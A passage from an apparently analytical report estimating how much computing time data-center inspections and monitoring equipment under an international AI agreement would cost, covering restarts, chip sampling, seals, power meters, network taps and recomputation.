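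Goodput also leaves out the time a cluster spends running below normal speed after a restart. The cluster took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95 percent. Including this warm-up, Reflection puts a typical restart at about an hour, and 19 times the job crashed again before it had finished speeding up. The chips did useful arithmetic at 21 percent of their theoretical maximum rate in steady conditions, but averaged 18 percent over all the steps they executed. By those rounded figures, the run lost the equivalent of about two more days to warming up.

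Reflection also stopped the run once on purpose, before the last fifth of the training steps, to relaunch it with fixes that included better hardware checks and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput was 73.2 percent before the relaunch and 92.3 percent after it. Over the remaining 3.4 days, that difference amounted to about 15 hours of training, far more than a planned restart would normally take. An inspection during such a relaunch would delay the run only by the extra time the machines stayed off.

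Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs did better, spending 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training despite 678 unexpected interruptions. Server maintenance caused 42 of them, so developers already lose some training time to technicians' routine work. The comparison with Beam may be unfair, though, because the two companies may count repeated work differently.

### Swapping a server without stopping the run

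Several research teams are working on hot-swapping, which means replacing a failed server without restarting the whole job. An operator could use the same method to hand a server to an inspector.

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each server keeps a copy of a neighbor's unique data in its own memory and updates it at every step. If a server fails, a spare takes its place and receives the copied data while the others wait. The job repeats at most one step. Recovery took around 40 seconds in tests on up to 512 GPUs. The researchers caused the failures deliberately and had spare servers ready, so the conditions were more favorable than in a commercial run. Zhao and colleagues report a similar improvement on 128 GPUs, where recovery time fell from about 1,000 seconds to 29.

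*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) handles failures in which the training program crashes but the hardware still works. It keeps the training state in the machine's memory, outside the program, and has a replacement program ready to take over. This was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best checkpointing methods in the comparison. It wouldn't help if an inspector wanted to open a server, because it only works while the machine stays on. The tests used at most 72 GPUs, and the figure of over 95 percent productive time on 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation.

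Meta has run a much larger test, on 98,000 GPUs. In its design, several groups of thousands of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and train on different data. If one GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. Salpekar and colleagues found that this cut the time training stopped after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time from 44 to 80 percent.

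The 44 percent comes from assuming a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute stall after each one. The paper calls the 18-minute figure an estimate in one passage and production data in another. The calculation also leaves out repeated work, which Xie and colleagues put at nearly 17 minutes per failure if the run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The stall and the repeated work together would take longer than the time between failures. A conventional run of that size would need much more frequent checkpoints as well as faster restarts.

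Meta's design could suit inspectors because it places each group within one building or part of a building. If a run had ten groups and inspectors kept one offline for 24 hours, the run would lose about 2.4 hours of work instead of a full day. No experiment has tested this, though. Meta studied only brief absences, and it extrapolated the effect on model quality from tests with 256 GPUs. A day-long absence would change how much data went into thousands of consecutive steps, and developers would want to know how that affected the model before they agreed to it.

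### Reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning is easier to interrupt in parts, because the servers that generate attempts at tasks often work separately from the ones that update the model. Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. About 80 percent of the hardware generated attempts. When one of those servers failed, the scheduler restarted its group or moved the group to healthy machines while the training program kept running. Only about 16 percent of failures affected the training program and forced a restart of the whole job. The run saved a checkpoint every two steps, so it never repeated more than two steps of training after a restart.

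Inspectors could therefore work through most of such a cluster by draining a few groups of servers at a time. Only the training program, which by Reflection's figures occupied roughly 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs, would need a full stop. Some work would still be lost if the operator didn't let the servers finish their current attempts, since an interrupted attempt restarts from the beginning. In one run, Reflection lost about 7 percent of a batch when a fault took down several racks at once, and considered that loss acceptable.

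Reinforcement learning is more exposed than pretraining to the loss of a site's outside network link. Beam's attempts often involved running code in disposable test environments spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions. Cutting the link, for instance to install a network tap, could leave thousands of GPUs with nothing to work on, even if it would not have disturbed pretraining.

The loss is also harder to measure. If inspectors took offline many of the servers that generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the training program would have to wait or learn from attempts by an older version of the model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues warn in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) that a reinforcement learning run can keep executing without reliably improving the model, so measuring the damage by how many hours the chips were busy could understate it.

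### Whether frontier runs still last months

A one-day stop takes up a smaller share of a longer run. Zhang, Lin and colleagues list training times of 3.5 months for BLOOM and 60 days for GLM-130B, both older models. Beam's pretraining took only 21.9 days, although the model is much larger, with 501 billion parameters in total.

After pretraining Beam, however, Reflection did two shorter runs of 69 and 25 hours to extend the model's abilities, and then the four-week reinforcement learning run. Back to back, the four runs would take about 54 days, as long as Llama 3's pretraining alone. A developer today might still spend two months training a model, but over several runs, and inspectors who needed the whole cluster to stop could visit between them.

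Beam isn't a guide to the biggest runs, because Meta and others have trained on 100,000 GPUs or more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seldom publish how long their runs take. Xie and colleagues write that leading models occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months, but they mention this as background and give no measurements.

Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, its roughly 4,000 servers would take about 74 days to accumulate the job's 678 interruptions. The paper calls the job recurring, so that total may combine several runs. Ninety days is therefore a reasonable figure for a long frontier run, although no published record from late 2026 confirms it.

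### What a day or four days would cost

The table shows what a run as long as Beam's and a 90-day run would each lose in a full stop, not counting the restart. The last column gives the computing time a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose.

| Length of full stop | Share of a 21.9-day run | Share of a 90-day run | Chip-hours lost on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 0.05% | 100,000 |
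| 24 hours | 4.6% | 1.1% | 2.4 million |
| 96 hours | 18% | 4.4% | 9.6 million |

The 24- and 96-hour stops match the longest routine inspections that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at Schedule 3 and Schedule 2 plants, respectively. They are worst cases, because an inspector on site for 96 hours would need the chips to stop for only part of that time, if at all.

A one-hour stop, announced in advance, would have made little difference to Beam. Including the restart and the slow return to full speed, it would have taken perhaps two hours, or 0.4 percent of the run. The job had already restarted 103 times, though with shorter pauses. A 24-hour stop would have been more noticeable, but still shorter than the 1.7 days for which Reflection used the cluster for other work. With a 96-hour stop, the run would have lost somewhat less time than it did to all its failures combined, which took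 about 3.3 days of goodput and the equivalent of about two more days in warming up.

Four 24-hour inspection stops in one run would take up as much computing time as one 96-hour stop and require three more restarts. A limit of two inspections a year, like the one for Schedule 2 plants, would cap the loss from 24-hour stops at 9 percent of a 21.9-day run, even in the unlikely case that both fell within it.

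The financial cost of a stop depends on the value of a chip-hour, and rental prices vary with chip type and contract length. Each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $2.4 million to the cost of a day's stop on 100,000 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, a one-hour stop would cost $300,000, a 24-hour stop $7.2 million and a 96-hour stop $28.8 million. The full 90-day run would cost $648 million at the same price.

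These figures would overstate the loss if the chips could do something else. If inspectors needed a training run to stop but didn't need to touch most of the machines, the operator could use those machines to serve customers or run smaller experiments. If they needed the whole hall shut down, a developer renting from a cloud provider would probably still owe the rent, and an operator that owned its chips would still bear their cost but save some electricity. In both cases the model would be finished a day later, while uninspected rivals kept training.

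## Site visits and equipment checks

Inspectors could do most of their work at a data center without stopping any chips. The table ranks eight tasks by how directly they involve the machines. Operators have measured how long restarts and post-repair tests take, but nobody has inspected a data center under an AI treaty, so most of the other times are estimates.

| Task | What stops | For how long | Basis |
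|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the building against its plans | Nothing | None | Estimate |
| Walking the halls | Nothing, though nearby repairs may wait | None | Estimate |
| Reading records | Nothing | None | Estimate, from chemical inspections |
| Counting racks | Nothing, though equipment moves may wait | None | Estimate |
| Reading serial numbers | Nothing, unless the number is on the chip itself | None, or as for opening a server | Estimate |
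| Opening a server | One server, sometimes its rack; the whole job restarts if it was using that server | 3 to 4 hours for the server; about an hour for the job | Server partly measured; restart measured |
| Removing a chip for laboratory study | As for opening a server | As above, then days or weeks without the chip | Estimate |
| Freezing the cluster to examine its memory | The whole job | Seconds to minutes if the job can resume; an hour or more if it must restart | Freeze estimated; restart measured |

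### Looking, reading and counting

Under the protocol in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the company sends a rack map, an inventory with serial numbers and its delivery records before inspectors arrive. Inspectors can then use the map to walk the halls. They might also compare the power and cooling equipment with the declared number of chips, since a hall that can cool twice that number would need explaining. None of this interrupts computation, though a technician may have to postpone a repair while inspectors are in the aisle.

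*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs to the list of things to examine. Wasil and colleagues point out that a company could doctor its logs, so inspectors would want to check them against electricity bills. Inspectors could also interview technicians one at a time.

Four inspectors would need about six hours to count the racks in a cluster of 100,000 chips, assuming 72 chips per rack (about 1,390 racks) and one minute per rack. Staff shouldn't move equipment between halls during the count, because inspectors could count the same rack twice.

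Counting racks is of little use if some of them are fakes. In a 2026 US criminal case, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends checking that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with the labels. It is easier to check that equipment works during a training run, because a rack that draws full power and gives off the matching heat is hard to fake, and inspectors can confirm both without touching it.

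While the job runs, inspectors can also read serial numbers from the outside of a server or use software to retrieve them from the chips. A cheat could defeat the first method by moving a sticker and the second by altering the software. Attestation, in which a powered-on chip signs a report of its identity with a secret key, is stronger evidence and probably takes seconds. Reading the number printed on the chip itself requires opening the server.

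### How operators already rotate servers out

Operators drain servers every day for repairs and updates, and inspectors could often use the same procedure. Meta (2024) described how it does this for its AI clusters. Its engineers keep more than 50 components up to date and carry out thousands of tasks a day that interrupt an AI server.

Meta updates its servers through a system it calls maintenance trains. It takes a small group of servers, known as a maintenance domain, out of service and applies every update that is due while the rest of the capacity keeps running. The train reaches every server within a guaranteed time. Some low-level updates take hours to install or require a reboot, so an inspector who accompanied the maintenance could often examine a server while it was already out of service.

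Taking servers out in larger groups interrupts training jobs less often but requires holding more machines in reserve. Meta doesn't say how large its groups are or how long a full cycle takes. If each group held 1 percent of the servers and stayed out for four hours, the train would reach the whole cluster in about 17 days. Adding an hour to every stop for inspectors would lengthen the cycle to about 21 days, with 99 percent of the cluster running throughout.

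Long training runs don't fit this schedule as well. Meta lets some services avoid maintenance interruptions where possible, so a server in a long run might go without maintenance until the run ends. A company could keep inspectors away from a particular server by assigning it to such a run.

Spare servers, like the two that Reflection keeps in each rack, are another way to give inspectors access. To free a server that the job is using, the operator would restart the job with a spare in its place. After the inspection, the original server can become the new spare, so the job doesn't need a second restart.

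### Opening a server or taking a chip away

To open a server, a technician drains it, shuts it down, disconnects it and slides it out of the rack. The inspectors compare serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and take photographs. The technician then reassembles the server and tests it. If the examination takes about an hour and the test takes as long as Reflection's, the server will be out of service for three to four hours. If inspectors need to reach the switches that join a rack's 72 chips into one machine, all 72 will probably have to stop.

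Studying a chip in a laboratory takes it out of service for much longer. Specialists might need days or weeks to compare its circuits with the manufacturer's design, and they may destroy it in the process. The operator can put a replacement in the server, so the training job has to restart only once.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested a less destructive option: removing the server's storage drives and sending it to a neutral inspection site. Companies that didn't want foreign inspectors in their buildings might prefer this. The random return request in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is similar. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a US embassy, consulate or trade office, and the US government could keep a stock of chips to lend out in the meantime.

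The paper argues that such requests would add only a small fraction to the chip replacements data centers already make. It cites a US supercomputing center that replaced about five of its 1,056 GPUs a year, or 0.45 percent. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year. A few dozen requests would add little to that total, but a sample of 300 would add two-thirds. The rate may also differ at a large commercial site, and five replacements at one research center are limited evidence.

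### Freezing the whole cluster

The most disruptive check would be to pause every chip at once and examine its memory. Inspectors might want to do this if they suspected that a cluster declared as serving customers was really training a model. The machines would have to stay on, because a chip's working memory is erased when the chip loses power.

The length of a freeze can only be estimated. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of working memory, so 100,000 of them hold 8 petabytes. The operator would be very reluctant to hand over this data, which could include the whole model. Instead, each chip could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, while the operator kept the full copy. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint in about 18 seconds, so a well-prepared freeze might take several seconds to a few minutes. If the freeze outlasted the communication library's ten-minute timer,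 the job would probably crash and need a full restart.

Shavit proposed spreading the work out instead. In his design, each chip's built-in software briefly interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the chip's share of the model's parameters to the server's storage, and records a hash for an inspector to read later. He assumed each chip would do this about once every ten days.

If each chip saved a snapshot of its memory once every ten days on average, a run on 100,000 chips would have 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. Shavit acknowledges that the other chips may all have to wait each time. If they did, and each snapshot took one second with no overlap, the run would lose almost 12 percent of its time. Taking many snapshots at the same moment would reduce the loss, but a central server would then have to send a signal, and a cheating operator who saw it coming could put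 false data in the memory first.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors wouldn't need to open every server. Suppose that 1 percent of a cluster's chips break the rules, for example because someone has disabled their activity logs. A chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99 to the power *n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, inspectors need:

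0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They would therefore check 299 chips, which is 0.3 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. The number would be the same for a million-chip cluster, but it grows quickly if fewer chips are in violation or the violations are harder to detect. If only 0.1 percent of the chips were in violation, inspectors would have to check 2,995. If 1 percent were, but inspectors failed to detect half of the bad chips they examined, they would have to check 598.

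The calculation assumes that the draws are independent, meaning that finding one clean chip doesn't make the next one more likely to be clean. Picking chips at random from the full inventory comes close enough to this, even if all the rule-breaking chips are in the same corner of the building. But 299 chips picked that way would be spread across about 270 racks. Inspectors would be tempted to reduce the walking by checking five whole racks instead, which hold 360 chips.

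That shortcut would make the sample much less reliable. The 1,000 rule-breaking chips might fill just 14 of the roughly 1,390 racks. Five racks chosen at random would include one of those 14 only about 5 percent of the time, even though inspectors would check more chips than in the chip-by-chip sample. To get back to a 95 percent chance of finding one, they would have to visit about 270 racks, as many as in the chip-by-chip sample, and check every chip in them.

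It would be better to open one server in each of those racks, plus a second in the few racks where the sample includes two servers. Opening a server takes all four of its chips out of use, so about 300 open servers would idle 1.2 percent of the cluster's chips, four times the 0.3 percent in the sample.

Sampling also fails if inspectors can choose only among drained servers, because a cheater would keep the 14 racks in a live run to avoid inspection. Inspectors should therefore choose from the whole inventory. If a chosen server is busy, they should seal it and inspect it when the run next stops.

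### Where the sampling idea came from

Shavit proposed chip sampling in 2023 as a way to detect secret training runs. An inspector would check the chip's serial number, read the hashes that it had saved, and make sure nobody had tampered with the logging. The company would then have to show which declared training run had produced each hash. For a run that lasts as long as the interval between inspections, his formula for the number of chips to sample is:

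*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the chance of detection that the inspectors want, and *q* is the share of the company's chips that the run must have used, multiplied by the chance that a chip in the run saved a snapshot during the period. Setting *p* to 0.95 and *q* to 0.01 gives the 299 chips in the earlier example.

Large runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would occupy about 3,800 H100s, or 3.8 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Shavit calculated that checking about 770 chips a year would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days. A run the size of GPT-3 would need only about 120 chips over the same period, so inspectors would have to check about 24,000 a year. These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit isn't evidence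 of a violation.

The paper assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. At that rate, a team of ten would need seven or eight working days to check 299 chips. To finish within 96 hours, the limit for a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 chemical plant, either the team would have to be larger or the chips would have to go to a central site, where Shavit expected the work to go faster.

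A company could also spread a forbidden run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring, because improvements in distributed training could let them train one large model together. If inspectors treated 20 such sites as a single population of 100,000 chips, they could still sample 299 in total, or about 15 per site. For 95 percent confidence about each site separately, they would need to sample about 290 chips at each, or 5,800 in total. Shavit recommended treating all the companies that might collude as one large company.

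Later proposals rely less on sampled chips to show what a company has computed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six independent layers of evidence. One is security features inside the chips, including logs like the ones Shavit wanted. The others are network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They doubt that the security features in current chips could withstand a determined government, and say that fixing this could mean replacing millions of chips.

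In their scheme, random inspections mainly protect that first layer. If a chip's defenses only leave evidence of tampering and don't prevent it, someone still has to examine a sample of chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes much the same procedure, in which inspectors choose chips at random by their identifiers and the operator gives them access. This change in purpose doesn't make each check less disruptive, because inspectors still have to open servers, but fewer checks might be enough if the other layers worked.

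### Accidents and delayed maintenance

An inspection meant to stop one server might stop a whole hall if somebody made a mistake. The best recent figures on what causes outages come from the Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators and certifies their sites. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45 percent of operators' most recent impactful outages, down from 54 percent a year earlier, though only 96 operators answered that question. In a separate survey about all IT service outages, which can also start outside the building, network problems were the most common cause.

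Of 220 respondents asked about significant outages in the past three years, 92 percent said human error had played at least a minor part, and about 30 percent called it a major contributor. The most common problem, cited by 59 percent of respondents to a related question, was staff failing to follow procedures. Some of these mistakes happened while people were installing or working on equipment, which is also when an inspection would carry the most risk.

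These figures don't show how often visitors cause outages, and the report doesn't yet cover large AI training sites in detail. The figures do suggest keeping inspectors away from power equipment unless there is a good reason to open it. The share of outages that operators blamed on fire-suppression systems also rose by six percentage points in a year, and Donnellan and colleagues think accidental activation may be one reason. Inspectors don't need to touch power or fire-suppression systems to count chips.

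Liquid-cooled racks add a hazard that older halls didn't have. Hoses carry coolant to metal plates on the chips, and removing a server usually means disconnecting its hoses as well as its power and network cables. A badly seated connector could leak onto other equipment or cut off the flow, and chips this powerful would quickly overheat and shut themselves down. A technician could also pull the wrong cable and cause an unplanned stop.

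Accidents would have to be frequent to matter much on average. If one visit in 100 caused a 24-hour unplanned shutdown, which seems pessimistic, the expected loss would be about 15 minutes per visit. The affected operator would still lose more than a day.

The operator's own staff should handle the equipment, as they do in chemical plants, where inspectors may not operate it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes video walkthroughs that keep visitors away from the hardware completely. A staff member carries a camera through the halls while a remote auditor decides where to go and which servers to open. Because AI can now generate convincing video in real time, the auditor also asks for unpredictable actions, such as holding up a code.

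Escorts and delayed maintenance would cause more predictable disruption. Every visitor needs an escort, and some escorts will be technicians who would otherwise be repairing servers. Operators sometimes impose a change freeze, when staff make only urgent changes, and they might do so during an inspection to reduce risk or keep the inventory stable. A freeze could last longer than the inspectors' work and affect far more machines than they check.

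Meta's 32,000-GPU job failed often enough that a 96-hour freeze would include about 37 interruptions. If every interruption disabled a server and nobody could make repairs, the job would use up 37 spares, equal to a little under 1 percent of its servers. An operator with few spares would run out. It would be safer to let technicians keep replacing failed servers and have inspectors record each change.

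### Short notice or long notice

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that inspections should often come at short notice and at random times, so that cheaters can't hide the evidence. Operators would prefer weeks of notice, so that they could open servers during planned maintenance. How much surprise inspectors need depends on what they are looking for.

Surprise matters most when inspectors check memory, because an operator could stop a forbidden job and overwrite the evidence within minutes. Even one hour's notice would defeat a cluster freeze, so the 12 hours' notice given for a chemical weapons challenge inspection would be too long.

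Moving hardware takes longer. Setting up a hall of dummy servers, or hiding 14 racks that each weigh more than a ton, would probably take days. A company that had smuggled its chips abroad would struggle to bring them back within the 24 to 48 hours that a random return request allows, but might manage it in two weeks. Advance notice helps least with physical tampering, because most attacks damage a chip in ways that Shavit considers nearly impossible to hide. With enough time, though, a company could replace the damaged chip and claim that it had failed.

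An agreement could reconcile the two interests by requiring inspectors to announce a visit weeks ahead but reveal which servers they want only on arrival. The operator would have time to arrange staff, spares and maintenance. Inspectors would seal the chosen servers at once, and if those servers were part of a live run, technicians would open them at the next restart. Beam's pretraining run restarted several times a day, so the wait needn't be long, and the inspection would add almost no downtime to a restart that would have happened anyway.

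Some visits would still have to be a surprise, because early notice would give a company time to remove hidden hardware. Wasil and colleagues point to the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. A quota like this limits the disruption, but a company that knew the year's inspections were over could cheat without fear of a visit until the next year. Inspectors should therefore keep one or two inspections in reserve.

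Inspectors could also stay on site. A team that checked ten randomly chosen chips a day would check 300 in a month. If 1 percent of the cluster's chips broke the rules, the team would find the first one after about ten days on average. The operator could swap out each day's ten chips during one of the restarts that already happen daily. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes continuous verification at declared clusters, with inspectors present in person as one method. It compares this with American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless government inspectors are there.

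With inspectors always present, the operator could no longer prepare for a visit, and inspections would take little computing time. But the draft also provides for a much longer stop. Like Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, it has the operator switch off the hardware when the treaty's technical body can't be sure that a cluster is complying. Baker and colleagues also include temporary pauses among their responses to ambiguous findings, but they list requests for clarification, focused investigations and closer monitoring first.

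## Installing and running monitoring equipment

Monitoring equipment collects evidence while inspectors are away, so a data center that installs it should need fewer visits. Conversely, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

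Installing monitoring equipment may stop some machines temporarily. After that, the equipment reduces computing capacity every day if it slows the chips or occupies some of them. A 1 percent slowdown delays a 90-day training run by about 22 hours, almost as long as a 24-hour stop, and a device on a single server could cause that slowdown.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers of evidence, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The table shows how ready they think each layer is.

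| Layer | What the site has to install | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Often nothing new | Basic versions are common, but current chips are probably too insecure; replacing 4 million of them could cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Devices that copy traffic, and trusted computers to analyze it | Some versions could fit existing hardware; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
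| Physical sensors | Power meters or similar, and trusted computers that re-run some work | Could fit existing hardware; some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Nothing | Ready to use; success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Nothing | Simple and familiar; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Familiar; other countries can't easily check the findings |

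Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work wouldn't stop any chips. They work best when many people would have to keep a secret, as on a large AI project. OpenAI's GPT-4 report listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report listed 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheating state could instead use a small, carefully vetted group, and that AI may take over much of the work these contributors do.

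The other three layers need more research before anyone could rely on them against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect most of the methods in their catalogue to need years of development.

### Cameras and seals

Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would want their own, in housings that reveal tampering, like the ones the IAEA uses at nuclear sites. A technician can mount a camera above an aisle and run its cables without touching a server, so installation doesn't require shutting down any chips. Cameras can show that nobody has removed a rack, but they reveal very little about what the rack is computing.

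Seals are numbered tags that break when someone opens a door or cover. Fitting them also takes no computing time, but repairs would break some of them every day. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day. If a third of them required a technician to open a server, staff would break about ten seals a day.

An agreement could let staff replace a broken seal in view of a camera and record the old and new seal numbers, which would take a few minutes. If every repaired server instead had to wait a day for an inspector, about ten servers, or 0.08 percent of the site, would be idle at any time.

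### Power meters

Many operators already measure how much power each rack uses, but inspectors would need meters that the operator couldn't alter. Some meters clamp around a cable, so a technician can fit them while the rack runs. Others sit in the circuit, and someone has to disconnect a cable to install them. Servers usually have several power supplies, so a technician can often move one at a time while the others carry the load, though a mistake could still cut power to the whole rack.

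A sensor that measures the current of a single GPU, like Kimpson's prototype, would probably go inside the server. Installing it would take the server out of use for three to four hours.

A power meter doesn't slow the chips once it is installed. Baker and colleagues would use its readings to check whether a cluster's power use matches the work its operator declared. If an operator were secretly running extra work, the cluster might use more power than the declared jobs need, or those jobs might take suspiciously long.

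Metering whole racks is imprecise. One chip is 1.4 percent of a 72-chip rack, so a single meter accurate to within 2 percent could easily miss it. If every meter at a 100,000-chip site were wrong by 2 percent in the same direction, they could miss the equivalent of 2,000 chips. Baker and colleagues say reducing the error might require one sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide.

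Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to disguise the training. They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code so that the inspectors can record what known jobs look like.

### Network taps

The simplest network tap for a fiber-optic cable is a passive splitter, which diverts part of the light to a second cable. A technician unplugs the fiber, inserts the splitter and reconnects both ends, which might take a minute or two. Training software can in principle wait that long, but the interruption may crash the job, so the operator should do the work during a planned stop.

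Once installed, a passive splitter adds almost no delay, but it weakens the optical signal, and some links can tolerate little loss. An active tap avoids this problem by receiving the signal and sending out a fresh copy, but it adds a small delay and another component that can fail.

The disruption depends heavily on where the taps go. A site may have only a few cables to the outside world, and if it has a second route, the operator can use that while the technician works. Far more cables run between servers. Inside a rack of 72 linked chips, much of the traffic runs over the manufacturer's own connections, which a technician can't simply unplug and split. Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping all traffic between chips would require redesigning this hardware. Taps farther from the chips would miss some traffic, so they might only supplement other checks.

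Storing the data is another problem. If each of 100,000 chips had a 400-gigabit link running at full speed, the links would carry 5 petabytes a second. Saving a millionth of that would still produce about 430 terabytes a day. Taps would therefore record only small random samples or fingerprints of the traffic.

Taps are also of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the operator won't share the key. An update by a team developing this equipment, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a proposed standard for protecting AI models against the most capable state attackers. The standard might require an operator to encrypt its internal network, but inspectors would need to read that traffic. The team says it has discussed workarounds.

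Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in having an operator divide the cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. The slow links could carry users' requests and the model's answers, but not the updates that chips exchange in training.

Training updates are far larger than text output. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes per token, the group would send out about half a megabyte a second. A full set of updates for a 500-billion-parameter model is about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. Sending one set at that rate would take 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of sets.

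The limit could work with small changes to existing equipment and without access to the operator's code. A site that serves customers could install it one group at a time. It would suit a pause on training but would rule out large training runs while it was in place. Developers can compress training updates, so the limit would need a generous safety margin.

### Security features in the chips

Attestation needs no new cable because the chip produces the report itself. Turning on the required security features usually means restarting the server, which the operator could do during maintenance. Some of these features encrypt data as it moves on and off the chip, which slows the transfers. How much this slows a job depends on how much of its time the job spends moving data.

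Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from the startup Lucid Computing that runs in a protected area of the chip. The software checks whether the chip is running a particular model or doing training, and gives outsiders a yes-or-no answer. This would reveal much less than a network tap, but it only helps if the protected area is secure.

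Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in existing chips are strong enough for monitoring. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading chip companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after they have built the chip. Replacing insecure chips would cost an estimated $120 billion, assuming 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

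Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor next to each existing chip, which is one form of an approach called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

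Installing the monitoring equipment would mean opening every server. If each of 12,500 servers were out of use for four hours, the site would lose 400,000 chip-hours. At two hours of hands-on work per server, 50 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 63 working days.

### Recomputation on reserved machines

Recomputation needs a set of trusted machines. The operator saves the code, data and checkpoints for a training run. The inspectors pick a short stretch of the run at random, repeat it on the trusted machines from the preceding checkpoint, and compare the result with the operator's next checkpoint. Small numerical differences are normal, so the test has to allow for them without accepting a false result.

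The trusted machines need protection from both the inspectors and the inspected country. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the inspected country controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. Building and securing the room doesn't interrupt the main cluster, but the machines take up power and cooling that the operator could use for other chips.

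A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would also take about 100 times as long to repeat work as a 100,000-chip run took to do it. Repeating a 14-minute stretch would take about 23 hours, so the cluster could check roughly 90 stretches in a 90-day run. If the operator had faked 5 percent of the stretches and the test always recognized a fake, inspectors would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one. If the operator had faked only 1 percent, the chance would be about 60 percent.

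At $3 per chip-hour, reserving 1,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $6.5 million, or 1 percent of the run's computing cost. The operator would also have to keep more checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 500-billion-parameter model is 6 terabytes. Saving one every 14 minutes would produce about 600 terabytes a day, although the operator could delete most of them once the inspectors had made that day's choice.

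A cheating party might also fabricate checkpoints for work it never did and design them to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

### Relying on company records

Some proposals would start with much less equipment. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing time and how it was used. Their aim is to slow AI development by moving computing power from research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, the share of computing power going to research on more capable models falls from 66 to 20 percent.

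Keeping the database would use almost none of the chips' computing capacity. However, Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

A 6 percent error could still hide a large training run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it would equal 6,000 chips, which could do about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at the speed Shavit assumed. That is more than twice the estimated training compute for GPT-4. The error might be acceptable if the agreement aimed to slow the largest projects, but not if the agreement banned runs of that size.

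### The 2026 prototypes

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August TIME article, describes a small group of engineers working on this technology. They include teams at Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, and Lucid Computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* outlines what each team is building.

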